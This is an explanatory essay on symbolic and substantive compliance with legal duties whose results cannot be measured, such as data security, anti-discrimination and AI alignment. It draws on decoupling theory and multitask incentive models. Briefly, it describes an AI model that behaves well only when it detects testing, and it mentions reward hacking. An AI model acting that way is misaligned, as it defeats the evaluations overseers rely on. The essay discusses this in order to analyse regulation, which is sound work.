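# Symbolic Compliance with Laws That Require Results Nobody Can Measure

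## Legal duties whose results cannot be measured

An inspector can measure a smokestack's emissions with an instrument and compare the reading with the limit in the plant's permit. Nobody has an instrument that shows whether an employer has discriminated, whether a tax office keeps its records "appropriately" secure, or whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Employment law and data protection law already impose duties whose results cannot be measured, and a legal duty to align AI systems would be another.

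Organizations under such a duty still have to show the regulator something, usually a written policy, an officer with a title, a training record or an audit report. These can change how the organization behaves, but sometimes they change very little, and an outsider may be unable to tell which for years. Sociologists of law have written about the problem since at least the early 1990s, and they call it symbolic compliance when little changes.

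An outcome duty is a legal duty to bring about a result, by whatever means. A process duty is a legal duty to plan, assess, document or appoint someone, regardless of the result. Statutes mix the two. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to take measures that ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk", which is close to an outcome duty. The same article lists a process for regularly testing whether the other measures work among those that may be appropriate. Article 5 adds that the organization must be able to demonstrate its compliance, and Article 32 lets it use an approved code of conduct or a certificate as one element of the proof. All of these provisions appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a judgment about a hacked tax agency. Even a duty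 about results can therefore give an organization good reason to produce documents.

A required result is an unmeasurable outcome when no available test can reliably show whether it has been achieved at the time someone judges compliance. For example, a break-in three years from now may expose weak security, but the auditor has to sign off this year.

### Rules about plans, actions and outputs

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of an organization's work it targets. Technology-based rules apply to what the organization does and prescribe particular equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to the output. For instance, a rule may cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer find the cheapest way to comply. Management-based rules apply to planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write procedures to control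 them, train its staff and monitor the results, but the government does not choose the controls.

In the terms used above, performance-based rules are outcome duties and management-based rules are process duties. Technology-based rules are neither, since they prescribe the conduct itself. An inspector can often enforce them by checking whether the equipment is there.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of regulation depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output, how similar the regulated firms are to each other, and how much they change over time. Performance standards are workable when measurement costs little, and the regulator can measure a well-correlated proxy instead of the output itself. For example, it can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs without putting a detector in the chimney. When firms are alike and their technology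 is stable, the government can find a good method once and require every firm to use it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

Food safety is one example. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable food sometimes has to ship before the results come back, and plants differ from one another. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) system. Each plant identifies the hazards at every stage of processing, chooses the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, checks the limits on a schedule, and records what it does when a limit is not met.

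The regulator relies on the firm's plan because it knows less than the firm does, so it is also badly placed to judge that plan. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat planning as "a paper exercise" to avoid plans that would work but cost money, and that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard no inspector would find. The early record of HACCP gave them reason to worry. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years into the program, most fish processors still had plans that broke the agency's rule. Some laws require even less. A Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals, for example, makes firms write a plan for using less of them but does not make them follow it.

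Process duties have nevertheless produced results. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum 2025), which argues for regulating AI in this way, cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP was introduced. These findings rule out the view that mandatory planning is always merely symbolic. In both fields, however, researchers could eventually count something, such as tons released or people taken ill, even if no inspector could count it at each plant during an inspection. It is much less certain how far the findings apply to a result that nobody can count even afterwards.

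### Why a result resists measurement

"Unmeasurable" covers several different problems, and a cure for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Sometimes the results of a legal duty cannot be measured because its wording is vague. After a file of patients' personal information leaked from the medical laboratory LabMD through LimeWire, a file-sharing program on the billing manager's computer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered LabMD to maintain a data-security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the order unenforceable because it bound the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*, 2018). According to Inside Privacy's *Eleventh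 Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers*, a trial court could not have determined whether LabMD was complying.

An order can avoid vagueness by being specific. The judges gave the example of an order to eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs. Anyone can check compliance with that order by trying to install one. But the order addresses only one way patients' data might leak, not whether the data are safe. Making an order this specific often means requiring conduct that someone hopes will lead to the result, instead of requiring the result itself.

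In discrimination law, the problem is often a hidden fact. The rule that an employer may not refuse someone a promotion because of her race is fairly clear, but nobody can see the manager's reason for refusing. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, explain that in "disparate treatment" cases, where an employee alleges intentional discrimination, judges have to infer intent from circumstantial evidence and tend to look for signs that the employer is a rational, orderly organization. A personnel policy can be such a sign. Better evidence would help, such as internal messages and records of how the same manager treated comparable employees, and so would protecting colleagues who are willing to testify. Making the statute's wording more precise would not help much.

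Other results are rare or arrive late, and data breaches are both. In July 2019 news media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from them was online. The breach affected more than 6 million people. One of them sued under the GDPR for 1,000 leva, about 510 euros, and the agency submitted documents to try to prove that it had taken all necessary measures beforehand. The Bulgarian courts then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the breach alone showed that the measures were not appropriate. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought it did not, as Digital Watch's *Advocate General of the EU Court of Justice provides opinion* reported, and the Court agreed.

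An example with invented numbers shows why that answer is reasonable but uncomfortable. Suppose a firm with weak security has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, and a firm with good security has a 2 percent chance. If a regulator starts out 50 percent confident that a firm's security is good, one year without a breach should raise its confidence to about 52 percent. Ten clean years would raise it only to about 70 percent. A breach in the first year is stronger evidence, making weak security about 83 percent likely, but it still leaves roughly one chance in six that the firm was well run and unlucky. Because serious breaches are rare, a regulator needs more events to learn from, and it can get them by pooling the records of many firms, counting near misses, or having specialists attack the system. Coglianese and Crum suggest something similar for AI, a mandatory central system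 for reporting incidents.

Finally, there may be no valid test at all. Coglianese and Lazer point out that no simple laboratory test exists for the safe handling and storage of chemicals. Major accidents are rare, so counting them is a poor substitute. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and in 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule on hazardous chemical processes that requires firms to analyze what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. The direct remedy is research to develop a test. Until that succeeds, a legislator can require good management or restrict the activity.

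Even when a result can be measured, as with smokestack emissions, a test can measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, makers of heavy truck engines had to meet an emissions limit in a laboratory test that averaged results over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness instead of low emissions. Volkswagen's cars later became the famous case of the same problem. Still, a regulator who suspects this can measure a truck's exhaust while it is being driven.

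That way out is harder to find with AI. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is testing it. A misaligned system may be very capable, but it works toward something its makers did not intend. An aligned system can still be harmful, because a system that faithfully serves a malicious company is aligned with that company.

Coglianese and Crum draw much the same distinction using dogs. One dog bites because its owner trained it to bite, another bites because its owner trained it badly, and a third refuses to obey. A duty to align AI would address the second and third cases and leave the owner who trained a dog to bite to other laws. The duty is so hard to check because of its clause about testing. A model that behaved well whenever it could detect observation would pass every test it detected, and making a test more realistic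 helps only if the model cannot distinguish it from ordinary use.

Some legal duties concerning AI do have measurable results. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to give an AI-assisted car brake the same performance test as any other brake. They doubt that this approach would work for general-purpose models, whose relevant outputs may be too numerous to list, hard to define, or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. Partly for that reason, they favor management duties, some of which the EU's AI Act already imposes for high-risk systems.

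Several of these obstacles often apply to the same law. A law that requires "appropriate" security uses a vague term, and the breaches that would reveal inadequate security are rare and happen late. If a regulator published an exact list of required controls, it would remove the vagueness, but at the end of the year it still would not know whether the list had kept anyone's data safe.

### Symbolic and substantive compliance

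An organization's formal structure is its official policies, offices, roles and procedures, as distinct from its daily work. The two can differ greatly, which organization theorists call decoupling. Krieger and colleagues note that none of the US statutes on equal employment opportunity explicitly requires an employer to adopt any particular structure. Employers still created antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal steps for discipline. Each is a symbolic structure, meaning a policy, office or procedure that signals attention to a law, whether or not it works.

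The last part of that definition means that a structure can be both symbolic and effective, even though "symbolic" suggests "empty" in ordinary speech. Krieger and colleagues review research which found that agreements with the federal office that oversees government contractors increased the number of women and minorities in management. The agreements contained goals and timetables for hiring or promoting them. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs also signaled attention to the law, as the agreements did, but they did little for the people they were supposed to help and may have harmed some of them. Krieger and colleagues attribute the agreements' success to tangible goals for which the organization will have to answer.

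Symbolic compliance is meeting a legal duty with symbolic structures that do not advance the law's aim, while substantive compliance is changing conduct in ways that do. Which one a firm is engaged in depends on what happens after it sets up the structures, so it cannot be determined from a list of them. Courts have still often treated such lists as evidence of compliance, and over time have drawn part of their idea of compliance from them. Sociologists call this process legal endogeneity.

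Symbolic compliance does not require fraud or even bad faith. LabMD had a policy against installing programs like LimeWire, but the billing manager had LimeWire on her computer anyway. A company can write such a rule in good faith and never learn that an employee has ignored it. Other firms cynically put as little into compliance as they can. But when outsiders cannot measure a result, the firm's own managers usually cannot either. A personnel director who sets up a grievance procedure and sees few complaints may be right to conclude that the workplace is fair. But there may also be few complaints because employees do not trust the procedure enough to use it.

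## How organizations separate formal structure from daily work

Sociologists, following Max Weber's work on bureaucracy, once thought that large organizations set up departments, job descriptions and written procedures because nothing else coordinates many people as well. But researchers who studied real organizations kept finding that employees often broke the rules, managers made decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, looked for an explanation of this formal structure that would hold even where it did not control the work.

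### Why structure and work come apart

In Meyer and Rowan's explanation, laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence all prescribe what a proper organization looks like. A hospital is expected to have a surgery department, for example, and a large employer a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan call these prescriptions "myths" because people accept them as rational without checking whether they work. Following them makes an organization look legitimate, which brings it money and support and protects it from blame. An organization can look negligent if it ignores them, so the owner of a building needs No Smoking signs whether or not anyone enforces them. Economic forecasts can reassure a company's investors even if nobody reads them, and if the company's plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts to show that they were prudent.

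Structures chosen to satisfy outsiders often fit the work badly. Outsiders' rules are general and the work varies, so a conventional treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, and a government curriculum may not suit a particular class. The rules also come from different professions and agencies, and they conflict. Meyer and Rowan note that if someone asks who decides what a school teaches, many people, from government officials to individual teachers, may claim that they do.

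Every way of facing these conflicts openly has drawbacks for an organization. If it refuses the prescribed structures, it loses support and may be unable to prove that it is efficient without them. If it follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from the outside world, the people who depend on it soon become disillusioned. Admitting that its structure does not suit its work undermines its legitimacy, and promising reform concedes that the present structure is wrong. Enforcing the structure through close inspection would only make public "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". The organization therefore keeps the structure, lets its daily work depart from it, and avoids examining the difference closely.

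Meyer and Rowan argue in their proposition 4 that organizations decouple the elements of their structure from activities and from each other because attempts to control the work lead to conflict and loss of legitimacy. Organizations hand the work to professionals and do not supervise them closely. They also describe their goals in terms of categories instead of results, so hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and schools produce students rather than learning. Data on performance disappear as hospitals try to ignore cure rates, public services avoid figures on their effectiveness, and schools play down measures of achievement.

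With no such data, people have to trust the organization. According to Meyer and Rowan's proposition 5, the more an organization's structure comes from these myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith. They do not consider the displays fraudulent. Employees who have publicly committed themselves to an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, sometimes by breaking its rules.

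Proposition 6 holds that such organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by their own managers and by outsiders, since inspecting people implies that they may not be competent or honest. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value. When inspections happen, they become ceremonies. An inspector might confirm, for instance, that every teacher has the right certificate without checking whether the students learn anything.

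Meyer and Rowan expect this separation in some organizations more than in others. They place organizations on a continuum. At one end are producers whose output is easy to judge and who succeed or fail by their efficiency. At the other end are organizations such as schools, research units and government bureaucracies, whose outputs are "difficult to appraise" and which survive because people have confidence in them. Customers and governments can inspect and reject a car more easily than a high school graduate.

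For laws that require unmeasurable outcomes, this continuum is the most important part of the theory. A car maker depends on selling a product that customers can test, but its equal opportunity office is supposed to produce fairness, which customers cannot test. For that duty, the car maker is in the same position as a school. An organization's place on the continuum can also change. Meyer and Rowan say that American schools moved from specific training judged by strict standards of efficiency to loosely defined services judged by certificates. They also note that redefinition sometimes makes standards clearer, so a good new test could move an organization back toward being judged by its results.

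Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical. Its examples illustrate the propositions but do not test them, and it ends by listing studies that might. The paper takes no position on whether decoupling is harmful overall. Decoupling shields ineffective work from scrutiny, but it also commits people to act in good faith, which may make an organization more effective in the long run.

Later fieldwork suggests that firms can decouple without planning to. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm's responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others emerged without intent.

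### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that demands for accountability and transparency increasingly push organizations to do what their policies require. Researchers who look only for policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, therefore miss means–ends decoupling, in which the organization carries out the policy but does not get the intended result. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling more common and more consequential.

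In a hypothetical case, the law requires a company to keep its customers' personal data secure. The company's policy requires every manager to check four times a year which employees can open the customer files, and to withdraw access from anyone who no longer needs it. But the managers are busy and skip the checks. This is policy–practice decoupling, and LabMD's ignored rule against programs like LimeWire is a real example. An inspector can discover the problem in an afternoon by asking for the records of the last four checks.

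Suppose the regulator starts asking for those records and fining companies that lack them, so the managers do the checks conscientiously. Suppose also that thieves almost always get in with passwords stolen from employees who do need access. The company then carries out its policy in full, but its customers' data are hardly any safer. This is means–ends decoupling, and the inspector would see no sign of it in the records.

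Some cases are hard to classify because the kind of decoupling an observer finds depends partly on how the company worded its policy. A manager might open an access list of 400 names and approve them all in a minute. She has carried out the policy if it requires a signed check, but not if it requires her to withdraw unnecessary access.

Stricter enforcement can turn policy–practice decoupling into means–ends decoupling because an inspector can enforce only what she can see. She can see whether the managers do the checks, but not whether the data are safe. Enforcing the checks advances the law's aim if they work, but if they do not, it closes the gap between policy and practice and leaves the data about as exposed as before. In that case the policy was already useless, but nobody could find that out while the managers were skipping the checks.

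Enforcement can also do harm. Bromley and Powell argue that when organizations monitor activities with an unclear relation to the goal, their internal structures become more complex, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their core goals. The company in the example might buy software to track the checks, hire someone to run it, and rewrite the procedure after every theft. If the money comes out of the budget for detecting break-ins, the data could become less safe than when the managers ignored the policy.

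### When strict rules work against the goal

Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that organizations in some fields cannot entirely avoid this conflict. He calls a field opaque when observers have difficulty seeing what organizations do, working out what causes what, and measuring the results. His example is voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade, which let producers label their goods if they follow certain social and environmental rules. A shopper cannot tell by looking at a banana how the grower treated the workers who picked it.

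Getting producers to comply is hard in an opaque field. Some do not know which of their practices matter, and some copy other producers whose methods are wrong. Others realize that nobody can see what they do and only pretend to comply. Wijen concludes that the people who run a standard need concrete rules that apply to everyone, strong incentives backed by inspection, and training in a fixed set of best practices. For example, a farmer can follow a ban on child labor and an inspector can check it, whereas an instruction to promote social equity would leave the farmer guessing what to do.

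The same measures can defeat the purpose of the standard. A problem like poverty has many causes that affect one another, so a rule aimed at one of them may make another worse. Conditions also vary by place and change over time. Fixed quotas for fish stocks, for instance, may be counterproductive because fish migrate. Producers could often reach the goal in another way that suits their circumstances, but a strict rule does not let them try it.

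Child labor is Wijen's clearest example. Critics of Fairtrade reported that many small farmers feared that enforcing the ban on child labor might lower their families' income and so reduce their children's chances of going to school. The critics also claimed that Fairtrade had unintentionally worsened the exploitation of small farmers by established cocoa bosses when it made the farmers join cooperatives.

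Wijen argues that in highly opaque fields, measures that remedy policy–practice decoupling tend to worsen means–ends decoupling, and vice versa. He does not claim that an organization with less of one kind of decoupling must have more of the other. He thinks the designers of a standard can soften the conflict between these remedies by considering the whole system when they write the main rules, encouraging producers to adopt the goals as their own, and creating special arrangements for particular local conditions.

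Wijen's evidence is thin. His Fairtrade examples come from critics of the scheme, and the one about child labor describes what farmers feared might happen. He himself notes that studies of sustainability standards have found positive, modest, negative and no effects. These mixed results are compatible with his theory, but also with many others.

A regulator can also be strict by specifying a result instead of the means, as the goals and timetables in US government contractors' agreements did. This is possible when the regulator can count the result, or at least a good part of it. Otherwise, it can be strict about little except the means, and Wijen's argument then applies fully.

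Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object that the two kinds of decoupling have little in common besides the name. An organization that does not carry out its policy is protecting its legitimacy, which works only until outsiders stop trusting it and start checking. If a policy does not work, the organization has a technical problem and must study costs, performance and design to solve it. Haack and Schoeneborn also argue that a gap between means and ends presupposes fixed ends, whereas people often find new goals when they see what means they have.

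They also consider Wijen's account too static. A company that announces a policy before carrying it out may become "morally entrapped" because its critics can hold it to its promise. The company may then gradually put the policy into practice, in which case a period of policy–practice decoupling could be a step toward the goal.

Wijen's (2015) reply, *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, points out that Meyer and Rowan themselves described formal structures as supposedly rational means to desirable ends. Wijen sees no merit in keeping a theory pure by ignoring whether formal structures work. He agrees that symbolic adoption sometimes becomes real, but he doubts that rule makers and rule followers will ever fully agree on what the rules mean, because opaque fields allow too many interpretations and the two sides often want different things. For example, a profit-seeking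 producer has a reason to avoid expensive pollution controls, no matter how often it talks to the people who wrote the standard.

A regulator can accept Haack and Schoeneborn's first point and still use the term "means–ends decoupling", because inspection can make a company carry out its policy, but only research can show whether the policy works. Their second point is an empirical claim about how often companies later put empty structures into practice. That seems to depend partly on the staff a company hires to run them.

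### Counting toilets and collecting clothes

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes means–ends decoupling at an international development charity. The researchers studied the charity, which they call TDO, over time. It worked on energy, food, water and poverty in Asia. People in donor countries had become concerned about how charities managed aid money, so TDO's head office in Britain began to count "beneficiaries", the people its work had reached.

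The Asia office took the count seriously. It had been good at developing small pilot projects to suit local conditions, but now it repeated existing projects to gain what outside evaluators called a "few thousand additional beneficiaries". It avoided advocacy, because the people who benefit from advocacy are hard to count and the effects usually take years to appear. Its health work turned into counting toilets. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director for Asian operations told the researchers that the work was recorded as a success, but that the staff considered it a failure.

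An economic model of incentives predicts this shift of effort toward whatever the employer counts. Surprisingly, the British director who introduced the count at TDO said he had not wanted the shift. He had wanted a number that would give supporters a sense of the charity's scale, and he was frustrated that some employees now thought the number mattered most. Ramoglou and colleagues conclude that he had expected the Asia office to treat the count as a ritual, and that the office had misunderstood him. They suggest that policymakers explain openly what they expect when they promote such practices. They limit their argument to accounting and auditing practices, and do not extend it to ethical commitments such as respect for people and the environment.

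The director's account should be treated with some caution, since he gave it after the trouble was apparent and had a reason to distance himself from it. But whatever he intended, the Asia office would have satisfied an auditor who asked whether it was following the policy. TDO would have done more good if the office had sent in rough figures and carried on as before. This is one reason to take Meyer and Rowan seriously when they refuse to call decoupling generally harmful.

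TDO's staff could see that the count had displaced their real work. Swedish clothing retailers show how such an arrangement can last. Stål and Corvellec (2022), in *Organizing Means–Ends Decoupling*, followed several fast-fashion companies that collected used garments, a practice meant to help create a circular economy, in which materials stay in use instead of becoming waste. The companies did collect the clothes, so policy and practice matched. But they separated the collection from their core business, both in time and within the organization, which obscured and justified the gap between the schemes' intended and actual results.

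In *A decoupling perspective on circular business model implementation*, an earlier study of seven Swedish clothing companies, Stål and Corvellec found that outsourcing and internal separation protected the companies' usual way of making money from the new demands. The companies also tried to influence what outsiders demanded of them. An inspector could have confirmed that the companies collected used clothes, but to learn whether this made a difference, she would have had to ask what happened to those clothes and how many new ones the companies were selling.

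### How some companies narrow the gap

Means–ends decoupling is not inevitable. In *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024) compared four multinationals under invented names: the mining companies SouthMining and NorthMining, the water utility WaterCo and the tobacco company TobaCo. They conducted 81 interviews, collected 70 reports, news articles and web posts, and identified 13 social or environmental programs that the companies had clearly carried out. They then asked whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought each program had achieved its aim. In three cases the managers thought it had and the beneficiaries did not, and the researchers sided with the beneficiaries. One was a whistleblowing program meant to make mines safer.

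Five of the seven programs at SouthMining and WaterCo achieved their aims, compared with one of six at NorthMining and TobaCo. Athanasopoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the companies ran the programs. SouthMining and WaterCo experimented, with local managers finding out what was happening around their own sites and changing the programs accordingly. NorthMining and TobaCo tried to be consistent, so top managers collected information from across the company and set common standards for all sites.

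NorthMining partnered with local authorities on a program meant to benefit people living near a mine in a developing country. The authorities were corrupt, and most of the tax money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent in troops, and many people died. "We obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes", the company's head of legal affairs told the researchers. SouthMining, by contrast, consulted the community about its HIV program, and within three years more than three quarters of its HIV-positive employees had voluntarily registered. The exceptions also fit the pattern, since the program that succeeded at NorthMining drew on detailed local knowledge and the two that failed at SouthMining and WaterCo did not.

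The comparison does not prove that experimenting caused the better results, because it covers only four companies and their programs were not equally difficult. Eliminating child labor from tobacco farming, which TobaCo tried and failed to do, is harder than reducing a water company's disruption to its neighbors. Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not entirely rule out differences in outside pressure. The method also relies on beneficiaries to notice whether a program has worked. People who live near a mine can often do that, but a company's customers cannot tell whether their data are secure.

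If the finding holds for legal duties, it is a problem for regulators. An outsider can check whether a company applies the same standard at every site, but that approach did worse. It is much harder to judge from outside whether a company is good at experimenting. Athanasopoulou and colleagues suggest asking who collected the information in a company's report, who has the authority to change a local program, and what the company has learned from its failures. A company could rehearse answers to these questions too, but it would have more trouble inventing a specific program it had changed and the evidence that led to the change.

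## Why effort moves toward what can be documented

When TDO's head office began to count beneficiaries, its Asia office moved toward work that had more of them. Economists can explain such shifts without assuming a misunderstanding. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) considers a principal, such as an employer, who wants several things from an agent, such as an employee, but can measure only some of them. If the employer ties pay to the measurable tasks, the employee works harder at those tasks and may take time away from the others.

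Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the narrow skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality, and if the employer finds a way to check quality, they may wear out the machines instead.

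### When weak incentives are better

Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel her kitchen. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the value of his advice. Without these the job is worth nothing to her. He finds an hour of work equally demanding however he spends it, and he is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. Holmström and Milgrom prove, in their Proposition 1, that among contracts that pay a fixed fee plus a constant rate for measured performance, the best one for this job includes no bonus for finishing on time. With only a fixed fee, the contractor does not care how he divides his hours, so he will divide them as she asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives him a reason to spend every hour on speed.

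This may explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion, even though delays are common and disruptive. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. If he cared only about the bonus, removing it would leave the homeowner with no work at all. A regulator takes a similar risk by asking for fewer documents, which helps only if the firm has some other reason to do the real work.

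In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes two ways to encourage a task that is hard to measure. An employer can reward the task using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the rewards for tasks that compete with it. He thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive probably contributed to the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk.

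*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) gives the theory some support with a field experiment in Chinese factories. Workers received bonuses for quantity, and hired inspectors secretly checked quality. The workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Those on piece rates already had a reason to favor quantity, which may be why the bonus affected them less. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems, whose developers also cannot score everything they want.

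### A firm that divides its effort

A small example with invented numbers shows how the model applies to a firm under a legal duty. The firm puts effort d into documents, such as policies, training records and audit files, and effort s into substance, meaning work that advances the law's aim. It gains m for each unit of d, because documents satisfy inspectors and win customers. It gains b for each unit of s, because, for instance, a data breach would cost it money. The two efforts together cost the firm

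½(d² + s²) + γds.

Because both efforts are squared, each extra unit of either one costs more than the one before. The number γ (gamma), between −1 and 1, describes how the two efforts interact. One more unit of substance costs about s + γd, so effort on documents raises the cost of substance if γ is positive and lowers it if γ is negative.

The firm increases each effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings in, which means that

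m = d + γs and b = s + γd.

Solving these two equations gives

s = (b − γm) / (1 − γ²) and d = (m − γb) / (1 − γ²).

The formulas are valid while both efforts are positive. Once substance has fallen to zero, a higher m only produces more documents.

| Situation | γ | b | m | Documents (d) | Substance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents compete with the work | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same firm, higher reward for documents | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
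| Same firm, still higher reward | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Documents help the work, no reward for them | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Documents help the work, with a reward | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Documents compete, with an inspection of substance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows could describe a software company with a few security engineers. A large customer starts to demand evidence for every security control, so the engineers spend more time taking screenshots and filling in questionnaires and less time fixing weaknesses. As m rises from 1 to 1.5 to 2, substance falls from 0.67 to 0.33 to 0. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67 to 2, so the company could truthfully tell the customer that it is working harder on compliance than before.

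In the fourth and fifth rows, the engineers' main document is a list of every system that holds customer data. While compiling it, they discover a forgotten server, and the finished list lets them fix each new weakness faster because they know where to look. They would keep some list even if nobody asked for it. When a customer rewards them for a better one, m rises from 0 to 1 and substance rises from 1.33 to 2.

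The same kind of list can help engineers if they compile and use it themselves, or take money from their budget and teach them little if a consultant assembles it the week before an audit. A regulator deciding which documents to require would therefore benefit from finding out whether the people who do the work use them.

Holmström and Milgrom also give a formula for the best reward when the second task is unmeasurable. With the cost function above and a firm that does not mind risk, the best m equals the value of a unit of documents to the regulator, minus γ times the value of a unit of substance. The regulator should therefore reward documents that are worthless in themselves if they make the real work easier. If they compete with that work, the formula gives a negative number, so the regulator should not reward them.

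Some measured output looks good but is worthless. Holmström recounts that some branch managers at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) models this kind of effort as "window dressing", which benefits the agent but is otherwise a waste. A rating organization that cares about the public's welfare might therefore want to withhold some information, to change how much window dressing benefits the agent compared with productive work.

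Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A firm might hire compliance staff to write the documents so that its engineers don't have to. If that lowered γ from 0.5 to 0, substance at m = 1.5 would rise from 0.33 to 1. But the two teams would probably still compete for the same budget. Where documents help the work, separation removes that benefit. At m = 1, raising γ from −0.5 to 0 would halve substance, from 2 to 1. A separate office can also become decoupled from the engineers' daily work.

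### Fines need a test that discriminates

A regulator can try to raise b, the firm's gain from substance, by inspecting the firm and fining it if substance is missing. For the company with γ = 0.5 and m = 1.5, an inspection that raises b from 1 to 1.5 increases substance from 0.33 to 1 and reduces documents from 1.33 to 1. The regulator could get the same substance without an inspection by lowering m to 0.5, and the company would then write no documents. But the regulator may not control m if customers and insurers also ask for documents.

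An inspection raises b only if it is more likely to flag a firm that lacks substance than one that has it. Suppose an inspector flags 30 percent of the firms that lack substance and 10 percent of those that have it, and every flagged firm pays $1 million. A firm without substance expects to pay $300,000 and a firm with it $100,000, so substance saves a firm $200,000 in expected fines. In general it saves

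(q₁ − q₀) × F,

where q₁ is the chance that the inspector flags a firm without substance, q₀ the chance that she flags a firm with it, and F the fine. If she flags 30 percent of both, substance saves nothing. Raising the fine to $10 million makes every firm expect to pay $3 million, and substance still saves nothing.

A large fine can compensate for a weak test, but it also penalizes firms that comply in substance. If the inspector flags 12 percent of the firms without substance and 10 percent of those with it, a $10 million fine restores the $200,000 incentive. Each firm with substance then faces an expected fine of $1 million.

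This is an example of a standard result in the economics of law enforcement, that letting off the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit the point to the economist Ivan Png in their encyclopedia entry *law, public enforcement of*. Letting off the guilty lowers the penalty people can expect for breaking the law. Punishing the innocent reduces what people gain by obeying it, and discourages useful activities for which they might be wrongly punished.

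Polinsky and Shavell note that fear of being wrongly found at fault can also lead people to take excessive precautions. If inspectors judge fault mainly by a firm's files, the obvious precaution is to write more files, so the fine raises m instead of b. In a firm where paperwork takes effort away from the work, a larger fine of this sort reduces substance, just as the customer's demands did.

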